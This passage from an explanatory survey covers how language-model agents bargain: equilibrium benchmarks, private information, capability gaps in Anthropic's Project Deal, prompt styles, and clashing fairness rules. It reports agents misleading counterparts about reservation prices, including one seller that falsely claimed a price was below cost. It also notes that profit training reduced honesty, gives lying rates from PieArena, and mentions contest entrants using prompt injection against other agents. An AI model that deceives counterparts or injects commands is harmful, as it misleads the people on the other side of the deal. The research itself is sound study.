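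*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) did give the agents numbers. In its game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against a copy of itself. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the computed equilibrium. After discounting for delay, they captured only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The models learned what the other side would accept by making offers, while Rubinstein's players can work it out at the start.

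A round takes seconds, so the real loss from this delay may be tiny. The discount factors still explained 90% of the variation in the split that the design could account for. With the values used, Rubinstein's formula would give buyers about 43% on average if both sides knew the demand. Buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Since each model faced a copy of itself, a gap in ability between buyer and seller can't explain these differences.

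Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured distance from the Nash bargaining solution most directly, using agents that haggled over ten kinds of groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's reservation price or only the range it came from. Five models played against copies of themselves, with 80 trials in each of four information conditions, and reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of them. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals, which would be 50% at the Nash bargaining solution.

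| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 29% | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 65% | 60% |

When both agents were informed, every model's average split was within seven percentage points of equal. However, a mix of deals favoring the buyer and others favoring the seller could produce the same averages.

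Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, use a measure that avoids this problem. For a buyer's value v, a seller's cost c and a price p, they calculate

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²

The score is the product in the Nash bargaining solution, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. The scale is lenient, since a 70–30 split still scores 0.84. The researchers tested ten models, each against a copy of itself, with limits of two, four or six messages. The agents took turns making offers, and the agent sending the last message could only accept or reject.

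With full information and two messages, completed deals scored 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.02 for GPT-6 Luna. With six messages, those scores rose to 0.92, 0.83 and 0.83. Grok 4.7 scored only 0.17 with six messages. Its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when the buyer started.

Grok's results are the closest to what selfish players would do, even though they look like poor bargaining. All the message limits are even numbers, so the agent that starts also makes the last offer, and there is no penalty for delay in this game. A selfish responder should accept any gain at the end, so a selfish starter can hold out for almost everything, however long the conversation. Models that split the surplus more evenly in six messages were closer to the Nash bargaining solution but further from this equilibrium. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, both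 sides make offers in every round, so neither has the advantage of making the last offer. This may be why their fully informed agents split the surplus so evenly.

### When one agent knows more

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the less-informed party took more than half of the surplus with all five models, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Economic theory usually predicts the opposite. A seller who knows the most a buyer would pay can refuse to accept much less, while the buyer has to guess how low the seller will go.

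The agents' offers may explain why the uninformed side did better. If a seller would accept no less than $1.80 for rice, and the buyer knew only that this limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, a typical uninformed buyer in the study would open at about $1.40. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. They then conceded a lot, but they had started so far out that they still finished ahead. Informed agents facing uninformed ones opened slightly less aggressively than when both sides were informed, and conceded more. Their final offers were worse for them by 13% to 21% of the surplus.

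Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare being uninformed to committing to a tough position. An agent that doesn't know its demand is impossible has no reason to back down, and an informed opponent concedes to get a deal. The effect depends partly on the messages the agents exchange. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage, but its uninformed sellers kept most of theirs.

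The pattern isn't universal. It didn't appear in Qwen3-8B before the same researchers trained it. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message games, sellers with exact information gained more when they made the single offer, as theory predicts. In their auctions, the informed side took a larger share with all four models they tested this way. Information seems to help when an agent can use it in a final offer, but language models have trouble using it in a longer negotiation.

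### Honesty, and training for profit

The informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study were willing to mislead the other side about their own reservation prices. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated their claims about these prices on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only one side was informed, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means that they mostly misled without plainly lying. In one conversation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents tended to be slightly too trusting, but the misleading claims didn't get the informed agents a better price.

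The exact ratings are less reliable than the comparisons between experiments. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the study's experiments in almost the same order but found outright lies more often. A human who checked 20 conversations gave lower scores on average than any of the language model judges.

False claims can also prevent a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 rejected an offer of $25 and said it was below cost, although it had already calculated in its private reasoning that $25 would bring a profit. The GPT-5.1 buyer, whose limit was $26.60, concluded that the seller's cost was probably above $25 and made a final offer of $26. The seller would have earned $3.60 at that price, but it refused again and both sides got nothing.

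Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for profit when it bargained with an untrained opponent that didn't know the trained model's reservation price. With $1.00 of surplus, a trained buyer would pay about 45 cents less than an untrained one, and a trained seller would get 35 or 47 cents more, depending on the training algorithm. With the 47-cent gain, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading. Honesty fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for trained sellers, although deception wasn't part of the reward.

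Bargaining harder also lost the sellers some trades, lowering their deal rates by 13 percentage points with one algorithm and 28 with the other. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, deals tilted towards the seller, and there were again fewer of them. When only the buyer was informed, the share of the surplus that the two agents realized together fell from 90.0% to 83.1% with the more aggressive algorithm. In the Nash demand game, two equally trained agents need not meet in the middle, because if the buyer has learned to give way, the seller's best reply is to demand more.

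Buyers and sellers learned to use messages differently. Buyers trained with the more aggressive algorithm used them to get better prices, and without messages their advantage almost vanished. Sellers trained the same way needed messages to get their demands accepted. Without them, these sellers still got high prices when they sold, but their deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% in the condition where only the buyer was informed.

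### When a deal may not exist

In the examples so far, both sides could always gain from trading. In real markets, a buyer often can't tell whether a seller's minimum is above her own maximum. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under this uncertainty, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if it must also give selfish players a reason to be truthful, leave neither expecting to lose by taking part, and work without a subsidy (as summarized in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). The theorem assumes that the two ranges of possible reservation prices overlap.

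A broker could ask both sides for their reservation prices and set the price halfway between them. If the seller's true limit is $1.00 and the buyer's is $2.00, a seller who claims $1.40 gets $1.70 instead of $1.50. He loses by exaggerating only if the buyer's limit is between $1.00 and $1.40, because then a worthwhile trade fails. The broker could remove the incentive to exaggerate by making each side's price independent of its own claim. The buyer would then pay the seller's limit of $1.00 and the seller would receive the buyer's limit of $2.00, but someone else would have to supply the missing dollar. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can avoid both the failed trades and the need for outside money.

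If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, even the best possible procedure completes only 56% of the worthwhile trades, those whose surplus is at least a quarter of that range. These trades produce 84% of the total possible gains because the lost trades are the least valuable.

This makes the Nash bargaining solution, which assumes that the players know each other's preferences, a doubtful standard for judging agents whose values are private. If two agents always traded at the midpoint of their true limits, they would complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, which the theorem rules out for selfish players with private limits. An agent that walks away from a profitable deal may therefore have bargained as well as its information allowed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues accordingly use the solution as a descriptive baseline, not a prediction.

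Language models can also complete more trades than is theoretically possible for selfish players. Deng and colleagues' agents traded about 92% of the time when neither side knew the other's limit, compared with a theoretical ceiling of about 74% in related models. That ceiling applies only to players who exaggerate whenever it benefits them. Agents that exploit their private information less than they could will complete more trades.

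The design of the experiments also partly explains the high deal rates. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice scenario, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Because these ranges don't overlap, a deal is always worthwhile and both sides can always accept $2.10. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agents had enough information to work out a safe price. The table compares this design with others.

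| Study | Does a deal always pay? | Do the agents know whether it does? | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 97.5–100% |
| Liang and Xu | Yes | Yes | 98.9% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, told only that a profitable price exists | Yes | Yes, but not at what price | 70% for GPT-5.1 (four messages), 80% for Grok 4.7 (six messages) |
| Bergemann and colleagues | In two thirds of cases | No | 86–98% of the cases where a deal paid |

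Erdogan and colleagues also ran bargaining games in which each agent knew only its own limit and that both limits came from the range $20 to $100. They kept only the pairs of limits that allowed a profitable trade, but didn't tell the agents this. In a third of the pairs, the surplus was $15 or less. By the calculation above, selfish agents would usually miss trades with a surplus below $20, so failing to agree in these cases isn't clearly a mistake.

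A deal rate can also include deals that lose money for one side. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the three oldest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most advanced ones never did. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, and in a third of them no price could benefit both sides. Agents rarely made deals in those cases, but GPT-4.1 sellers agreed to a loss 11.5% of the time when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. In deals that benefited both sides, sellers, who always named the first price, usually took more than half of the surplus. When two copies of o3 bargained, the seller got 67.7% on average. The prompts advised all the agents to open aggressively, so the models may split the surplus differently by default.

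*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, 2026) studied a game in which groups of three traded colored chips. The chips were worth different amounts to each player, and players knew only their own values. The players were 216 people, two models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and a purpose-built Bayesian program. The program tracked the probability of each set of values the other players might have, ruled out sets that didn't fit their decisions, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

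The Bayesian programs captured 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, people and GPT-4o 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals but bargained differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often gave more than they received and sometimes proposed trades that would leave them worse off. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave, and many of their proposals were rejected. Each group contained only one kind of player, so we can't tell from the study how the generous models would have fared against the Bayesian programs. The study also measured total gains rather than the Nash product.

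*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that people came closer to the Nash bargaining solution than small OpenAI models of that time did. In its negotiation, the two sides could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000. People reliably settled around $230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. Under the same restriction, every language-model buyer opened at $225,000.

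### Does telling everyone everything help?

If private information causes waste, full disclosure should reduce it. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in three kinds of market by comparing coarse information with exact figures. The results depended on both the market and the model.

In bargaining over a single good, the coarse version told both agents only that a profitable price existed. With six messages, full disclosure of the exact figures raised the average Nash score, counting failed negotiations as zero, for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, because the exact figures led to much less equal agreements. GPT-5.1 also did worse. With full disclosure, it often waited until the last possible offer, and in 13 of the 17 negotiations where it made that offer, it demanded more than it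 had before.

Disclosure reduced total gains the most in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, and a buyer and seller traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The coarse version of the disclosure ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. Disclosing exact values and costs reduced total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%.

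Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain these losses, because the agents had no private information under full disclosure. They faced the problem of the Nash demand game. A buyer who knows that the seller's cost is $1.00 may bid $1.30, while a seller who knows that the rice is worth $2.00 to the buyer asks for $1.70, so they don't trade. The auction's ranking still matched the right buyers and sellers, but their prices were incompatible. Nine models completed fewer trades in the markets where every efficient trade had a wide margin.

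In the third market, two agents swapped goods, and each preferred the good that the other had more of. Exact values helped some models find better swaps and helped others work out how little they could give away. Claude Sonnet 5's total gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, full disclosure raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's share of the maximum by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

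## Does the more capable agent take the larger share?

When two language models bargain, the more capable one usually gets better terms, though its advantage can disappear if the models come from different developers. More capable models also waste less of the surplus. When the other side upgrades its agent, a person with a weaker agent therefore gains only if the surplus grows enough to make up for their smaller share.

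### A number for bargaining power

Nash's symmetry condition leaves no room for a stronger bargainer. Economists who want to allow for one drop that condition and keep the other three. The solution is then the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures player 1's bargaining power. If α is one half, the formula gives the ordinary Nash bargaining solution.

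In the rice trade, with $1.00 of surplus, let the seller be player 1 and let x be his gain in dollars. The weighted product is x^α × (1 − x)^(1 − α), and it is largest where

α/x = (1 − α)/(1 − x)

which gives x = α. The seller's share of the surplus is therefore equal to his bargaining power. If he sells the rice for $1.60, he gets 60% of the surplus and α is 0.6.

This number summarises the result of a negotiation but doesn't explain it. The seller may have got $1.60 because he was more patient, knew the buyer's limit, made the last offer or argued well. In Rubinstein's model, patience alone can give a buyer a bargaining power of two thirds.

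A mistake about the disagreement point also changes the estimate of α. Suppose the rice sells for $1.30 and the seller would have accepted $1.00. If the buyer's only alternative costs $2.00, the surplus is $1.00, the seller gets 30 cents of it, and α is 0.3. But if she could have bought the rice elsewhere for $1.60, the surplus is only 60 cents and α is 0.5. The calculation also assumes that both sides value money in proportion to its amount. It would give the wrong α for the risk-averse person in Garrido-Merchán's example, who got only a third of the pie with an α of one half.

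Failed negotiations have no split, so α doesn't account for them. A seller who takes 60% of the surplus but loses a quarter of his deals averages 45 cents per dollar of available surplus, less than the 50 cents he would average by taking half and closing every deal.

### When one side has the better model

In *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a short interview what to trade and at what prices. The agents then haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model.

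In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when represented by Opus than by Haiku. The median price was $12. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. One person's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

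A small difference in price can mean a large difference in shares of the surplus. In *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025), a buyer's agent with a budget haggled with a seller's agent that knew the wholesale cost. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about such research, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. If a seller will accept as little as $950 for a phone and the buyer will pay up to $1,050, then paying 2% more, $1,020 instead of $1,000, costs the buyer a fifth of the surplus and raises the seller's α from 0.5 to 0.7.

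The most general evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In more than 5,000 games, over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. One measure of capability was a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable models took more of the surplus from weaker ones, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Capability gaps had less stable effects in the item and budget games than in treaty bargaining. Letting a model reason more before replying did not reliably help it bargain.

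But capability doesn't always decide the split. Liang and Xu found the expected pattern between two OpenAI models. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But when the best models from different developers met, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's Gemini took 67% as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller. This suggests that Qwen buyers got 70% against copies of themselves at least partly because Qwen is a weak seller. An α calculated from one pairing is therefore a poor guide to how either model will do in another.

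A model can also be good at bargaining without being very capable in general. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters that was trained to act as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller not used in its training, it earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer and −0.27 for the Qwen model before training. Some other models reached agreement more often than the trained one, but conceded more to do so.

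The weaker side may also be a person without an agent. *PieArena* (2026) compares language agents with business students. According to the same team's short announcement, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, the agents they built outperformed trained Yale MBAs. *PieArena* also reports lying rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for models from xAI. A principal who chose an agent only by its profits would miss this difference.

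### What instructions can change

Some people in Project Deal told their agents to be friendly, and others told theirs to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set much higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. They also didn't significantly improve the chance of a sale or lower the prices buyers paid.

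Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

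Yet instructions about patience had a very large effect in Liang and Xu's experiments. The discount factors in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in the split that the design could account for, while capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer together explained 10%. The 90% figure leaves out variation that the design couldn't account for, and it depends on how widely the researchers chose to vary the discount factors.

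A principal can give an agent a discount factor that differs from the principal's own. Suppose a seller makes the first offer and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer 47% of the surplus. If the buyer tells her agent to act as if her discount factor were 0.95, and the seller believes it, she gets 66%, even though her real discount factor is still 0.9.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, both agents knew both discount factors. In an ordinary market, a seller can't check whether the buyer's agent is really as patient as it seems, and he can give his own agent the same instruction. If both sides do this, their advantages cancel out, and the talks may take longer. Liang and Xu also found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a principal can't always choose the highest setting.

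The largest test of instructions was a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices and the terms of rental and job contracts. In the contract negotiations, agents could increase the total gain by conceding on issues that mattered more to the other side. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). The table shows the effects.

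| | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer prompts | More points for the agent and more joint value in contracts | Fewer points for the agent, no significant effect on joint value |
| More dominant prompts | More value claimed by the agent over prices | More points in contracts and more value claimed over prices |

Warm agents did well because they reached more deals, though on worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms but lost some of that advantage when talks failed. MIT Sloan, the business school where several of the researchers work, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away. Measuring only the split in completed deals would have overstated the benefit of dominance.

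Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to Axelrod's finding that "nice" programs did well. The resemblance is loose, because Axelrod's nice programs never defected first, while a warm agent can talk and act friendly and still demand a large share. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Some entrants used tactics with no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them.

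These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A competition with 180,000 negotiations can detect much smaller effects than a market with 69 people. Its entrants also spent days refining their prompts, while people in the market mentioned their preferences in a ten-minute interview. An agent told to "negotiate hard" must still work out how, whereas a discount factor changes which offers are worth accepting.

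### A larger surplus or a larger slice

There is good evidence that better models create more value. Zhang and colleagues found that joint gains rose with capability. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models captured 91.0% of the possible surplus before subtracting the cost of delay, and the most advanced captured 98.9%. The advanced models took slightly longer to agree, apparently because they kept searching for better terms instead of accepting an early offer. Upgrading a weak agent also protects its principal from the loss-making contracts that the weakest models sometimes accepted.

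But the other side doesn't necessarily benefit. Someone who got half of the surplus at 91.0% needs only 46% of it at 98.9% to do equally well, so an upgraded opponent can take up to 54% before that person loses. Within one developer's range, reversing which side had the stronger model moved the split by roughly 17 percentage points, or about 8.5 points either way from an equal split, which would make the weaker side worse off. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini buyers was under 3 points, so both sides could gain. This comparison favors the upgrade because it assumes that improving one agent raises the surplus as much as improving both. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

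Some exploitation reduces the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models. When GPT-4.1 sellers in those experiments agreed to a loss against o3, no price could have benefited both sides, so the seller must have lost more than the buyer gained. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) probably describes the same research, since the numbers of models and negotiations match. It reports a Yale study of which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain, but names neither the models nor the winner.

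Project Deal provides little evidence that Opus agents increased the total number of deals. The run that determined the real exchange used only Opus agents and produced 186 deals. All four runs together produced 782, so the other three, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. In the mixed markets, Opus users may have made some of their extra deals at the expense of people represented by Haiku.

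If a better model only moves money between buyer and seller, the decision to upgrade is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Opus costs each side $1 more per deal than Haiku, and Anthropic's estimated price effects are right. The table shows each side's gain or loss in dollars, seller first, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents.

| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer upgrades to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps Haiku | 0, 0 | −2.45, +1.45 |
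| Seller upgrades to Opus | +1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

Each side does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, both end up worse off than if neither had. The two price effects nearly cancel, and the $2 goes to the company that sells the model. If two Opus agents created more than $2 of extra surplus per deal, upgrading could benefit both sides. Anthropic did not measure this surplus, because a price doesn't show how much an item was worth to the buyer or the seller.

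### Whether people notice a worse deal

After Project Deal's markets closed, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each run, without revealing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

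Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the survey is too small to show that people can't notice it. Even a split of 19 to 9 would not have been statistically significant, and the preferences leaned towards Opus. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money that Anthropic had given them, so a few dollars may have mattered less to them than which objects they got.

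A bad price is hard to recognise from one side of a deal. A buyer who pays $65 for a broken bike knows the price is within her budget, but she doesn't know that the seller's agent might have accepted $38. Anthropic could see the difference only because it had run the same market several times with different models. A pleasant negotiation doesn't help the buyer judge the price either. One entrant in the MIT competition told an agent named "Therapist 2.0" to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get as much as it could.

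Mistakes about what a person wants are easier to spot. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books and compared their rankings with their agents' guesses. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the right order, while random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well on the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

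## What happens when two agents follow different rules of fairness?

Two agents can be honest, equally capable and willing to cooperate, and still end up with nothing because they disagree about what is fair. The Nash bargaining solution is one of several rules for dividing gains, and principals who all want a fair result may give their agents different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement and describes each rule as a welfare function, which ranks outcomes by combining the players' payoffs.

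### Three rivals to the Nash solution

The table compares four rules that economists often discuss. All four lead to Pareto-optimal agreements and treat the players alike, so they differ only in the other conditions they meet.

| Rule | Agreement | Independent of the units? | Independent of unchosen options? | Can a new option hurt a player? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
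| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each player gets the same fraction of the most they could gain | Yes | No | Only if it changes the most that someone could gain |
| Egalitarian | Largest possible gain for whoever gains less | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | No | Yes | Yes |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the rice trade, the seller needs at least $1.00 and the buyer will pay up to $2.00, so both rules set the price at $1.50. If a new law caps the price at $1.50, the Nash price stays at $1.50, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky price falls to $1.33. Under the cap, the buyer could gain up to $1.00 and the seller at most 50 cents, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the buyer twice as much gain as the seller.

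The seller can defend $1.50 with Nash's argument, since the law has only removed prices that the two weren't going to choose. The buyer can reply that the seller is now getting the best price he could possibly get, while she gives up half of what she could have gained, so only she is making concessions. A defender of independence would answer that her rule lets prices nobody will pay affect the deal. Her rule would also give agents a reason to propose outrageous options, since raising the most an agent could gain raises its share. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a deal by what the players get or by how much each has given up.

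The other argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule concerns new options. Suppose two firms can earn 75 each from a joint project, or one can earn 100 and the other nothing. They can also use a lottery to choose between these options. The Nash solution is 75 each. Then a new project becomes available that pays firm A 100 and firm B 70. For any amount firm A earns, firm B can now earn at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution moves to the new project, and firm B loses 5. An agent working for firm B would therefore have a reason not to disclose the project if it discovered it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the firms would use a lottery that gives each of them about 77 on average, so both would gain.

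Stastny and colleagues list this protection as a general property of the rule, but it doesn't always hold. Repealing the price cap adds options to the rice trade, but it also raises the most the seller could gain, which lowers the buyer's gain from 67 cents to 50. The egalitarian rule protects both players in every case. In the rice trade, it gives each of them 50 cents with or without the cap.

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules, unlike the other two, compare one player's gains with the other's, so they need a common unit. Their defenders think we make such comparisons all the time, and that a rule leaves out something important if it doesn't distinguish a large benefit from a small one. The economist John Harsanyi defended the utilitarian rule by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being either player. They would want the highest average, which means the highest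 sum. An egalitarian would object that nobody actually gets the average, and that one player has to accept the worse result.

The pie from Garrido-Merchán's example separates the rules. One person's utility is x, her share of the pie, and the other person is risk-averse and has a utility of √(1 − x). The Nash solution gives her two thirds. Either person would get a utility of 1 from the whole pie, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes their utilities equal:

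x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0

This gives x = 0.618, and both get a utility of 0.618. The sum of utilities is largest at x = 0.75. The table shows her share under each rule, before and after doubling the numbers that measure the risk-averse person's utility.

| Rule | Her share | Her share after the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Egalitarian | 61.8% | 82.8% |
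| Utilitarian | 75.0% | 0% |

The egalitarian rule now gives her more of the pie to keep their totals equal, because every slice adds more to his total than to hers. The utilitarian rule gives him all of it for the same reason. An AI agent's rewards are numbers that its designer chose, so two designers who want to use either rule first have to agree on how one agent's points compare with the other's.

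### How a small difference can ruin a deal

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ by only about five percentage points here, but that can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose the two people play the Nash demand game. She demands the 66.7% that the Nash rule gives her, and he demands the 38.2% that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him. Their demands add up to 104.9%, so both get nothing. If they swapped rules, they would demand 61.8% and 33.3% and reach a deal, with 4.9% of the pie left over. In this game, the disagreement prevents a deal only when each side follows the rule that favors it.

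Baumann uses the same pair of rules to explain why cooperation is harder to define outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. An offer that one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to the other, even if both know all the payoffs.

Stastny and colleagues study a starker case, in which no compromise exists between the two agreements. Suppose Rose and Bill each choose a concert without seeing the other's choice, and enjoy it only if they go to the same one. Rose's payoff is listed first.

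| | Bill chooses Bach | Bill chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rose chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rose chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by breaking an agreement, so this game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if they agree on Bach and Bill goes to Stravinsky, he gets 0 instead of 1. Both agreements are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. Bach gives the larger total payoff (5 rather than 4), but Stravinsky gives the higher minimum payoff (2 rather than 1).

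The product of payoffs is 4 for either concert. If Rose and Bill toss a coin that both can see, they expect 3 and 1.5, and the product rises to 4.5, the highest possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also leads to the coin toss, since it gives each of them three quarters of the most they could get. If each randomises privately instead, the best they can do in equilibrium is 1.33 for Rose and 0.67 for Bill, because they end up at different concerts more often than not.

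If Rose's agent always maximises the sum and Bill's always maximises the smaller payoff, hers goes to Bach, his goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Unlike in the demand game, swapping the rules doesn't help, because each agent would then go to the concert that is better for the other side, and both would still get nothing.

Normative disagreement doesn't cover every selfish demand. Stastny and colleagues describe a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). A player who insists on (1, 11) can't appeal to any rule that treats the players alike, because that agreement has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. If the concert payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, and no impartial rule would rank anything higher. Normative disagreement therefore arises in asymmetric games with more than one reasonable agreement.

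### Agents trained apart

Two companies that train their agents separately may not discover that the agents follow different rules of fairness until they meet. To study this, Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents trained together play each other, with cross-play between agents from separate training runs. They used LOLA, which has no explicit rule of fairness, and a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that has one.

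Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat for games too complicated for an agent to just copy its partner's last move. The agent learns a cooperative policy for both players and a separate policy for punishment. It cooperates until it detects a defection, punishes for a while, and then returns to cooperation. In the original version, the cooperative policy maximised the sum of the players' rewards. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function. They used both the sum and an inequality-averse rule that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

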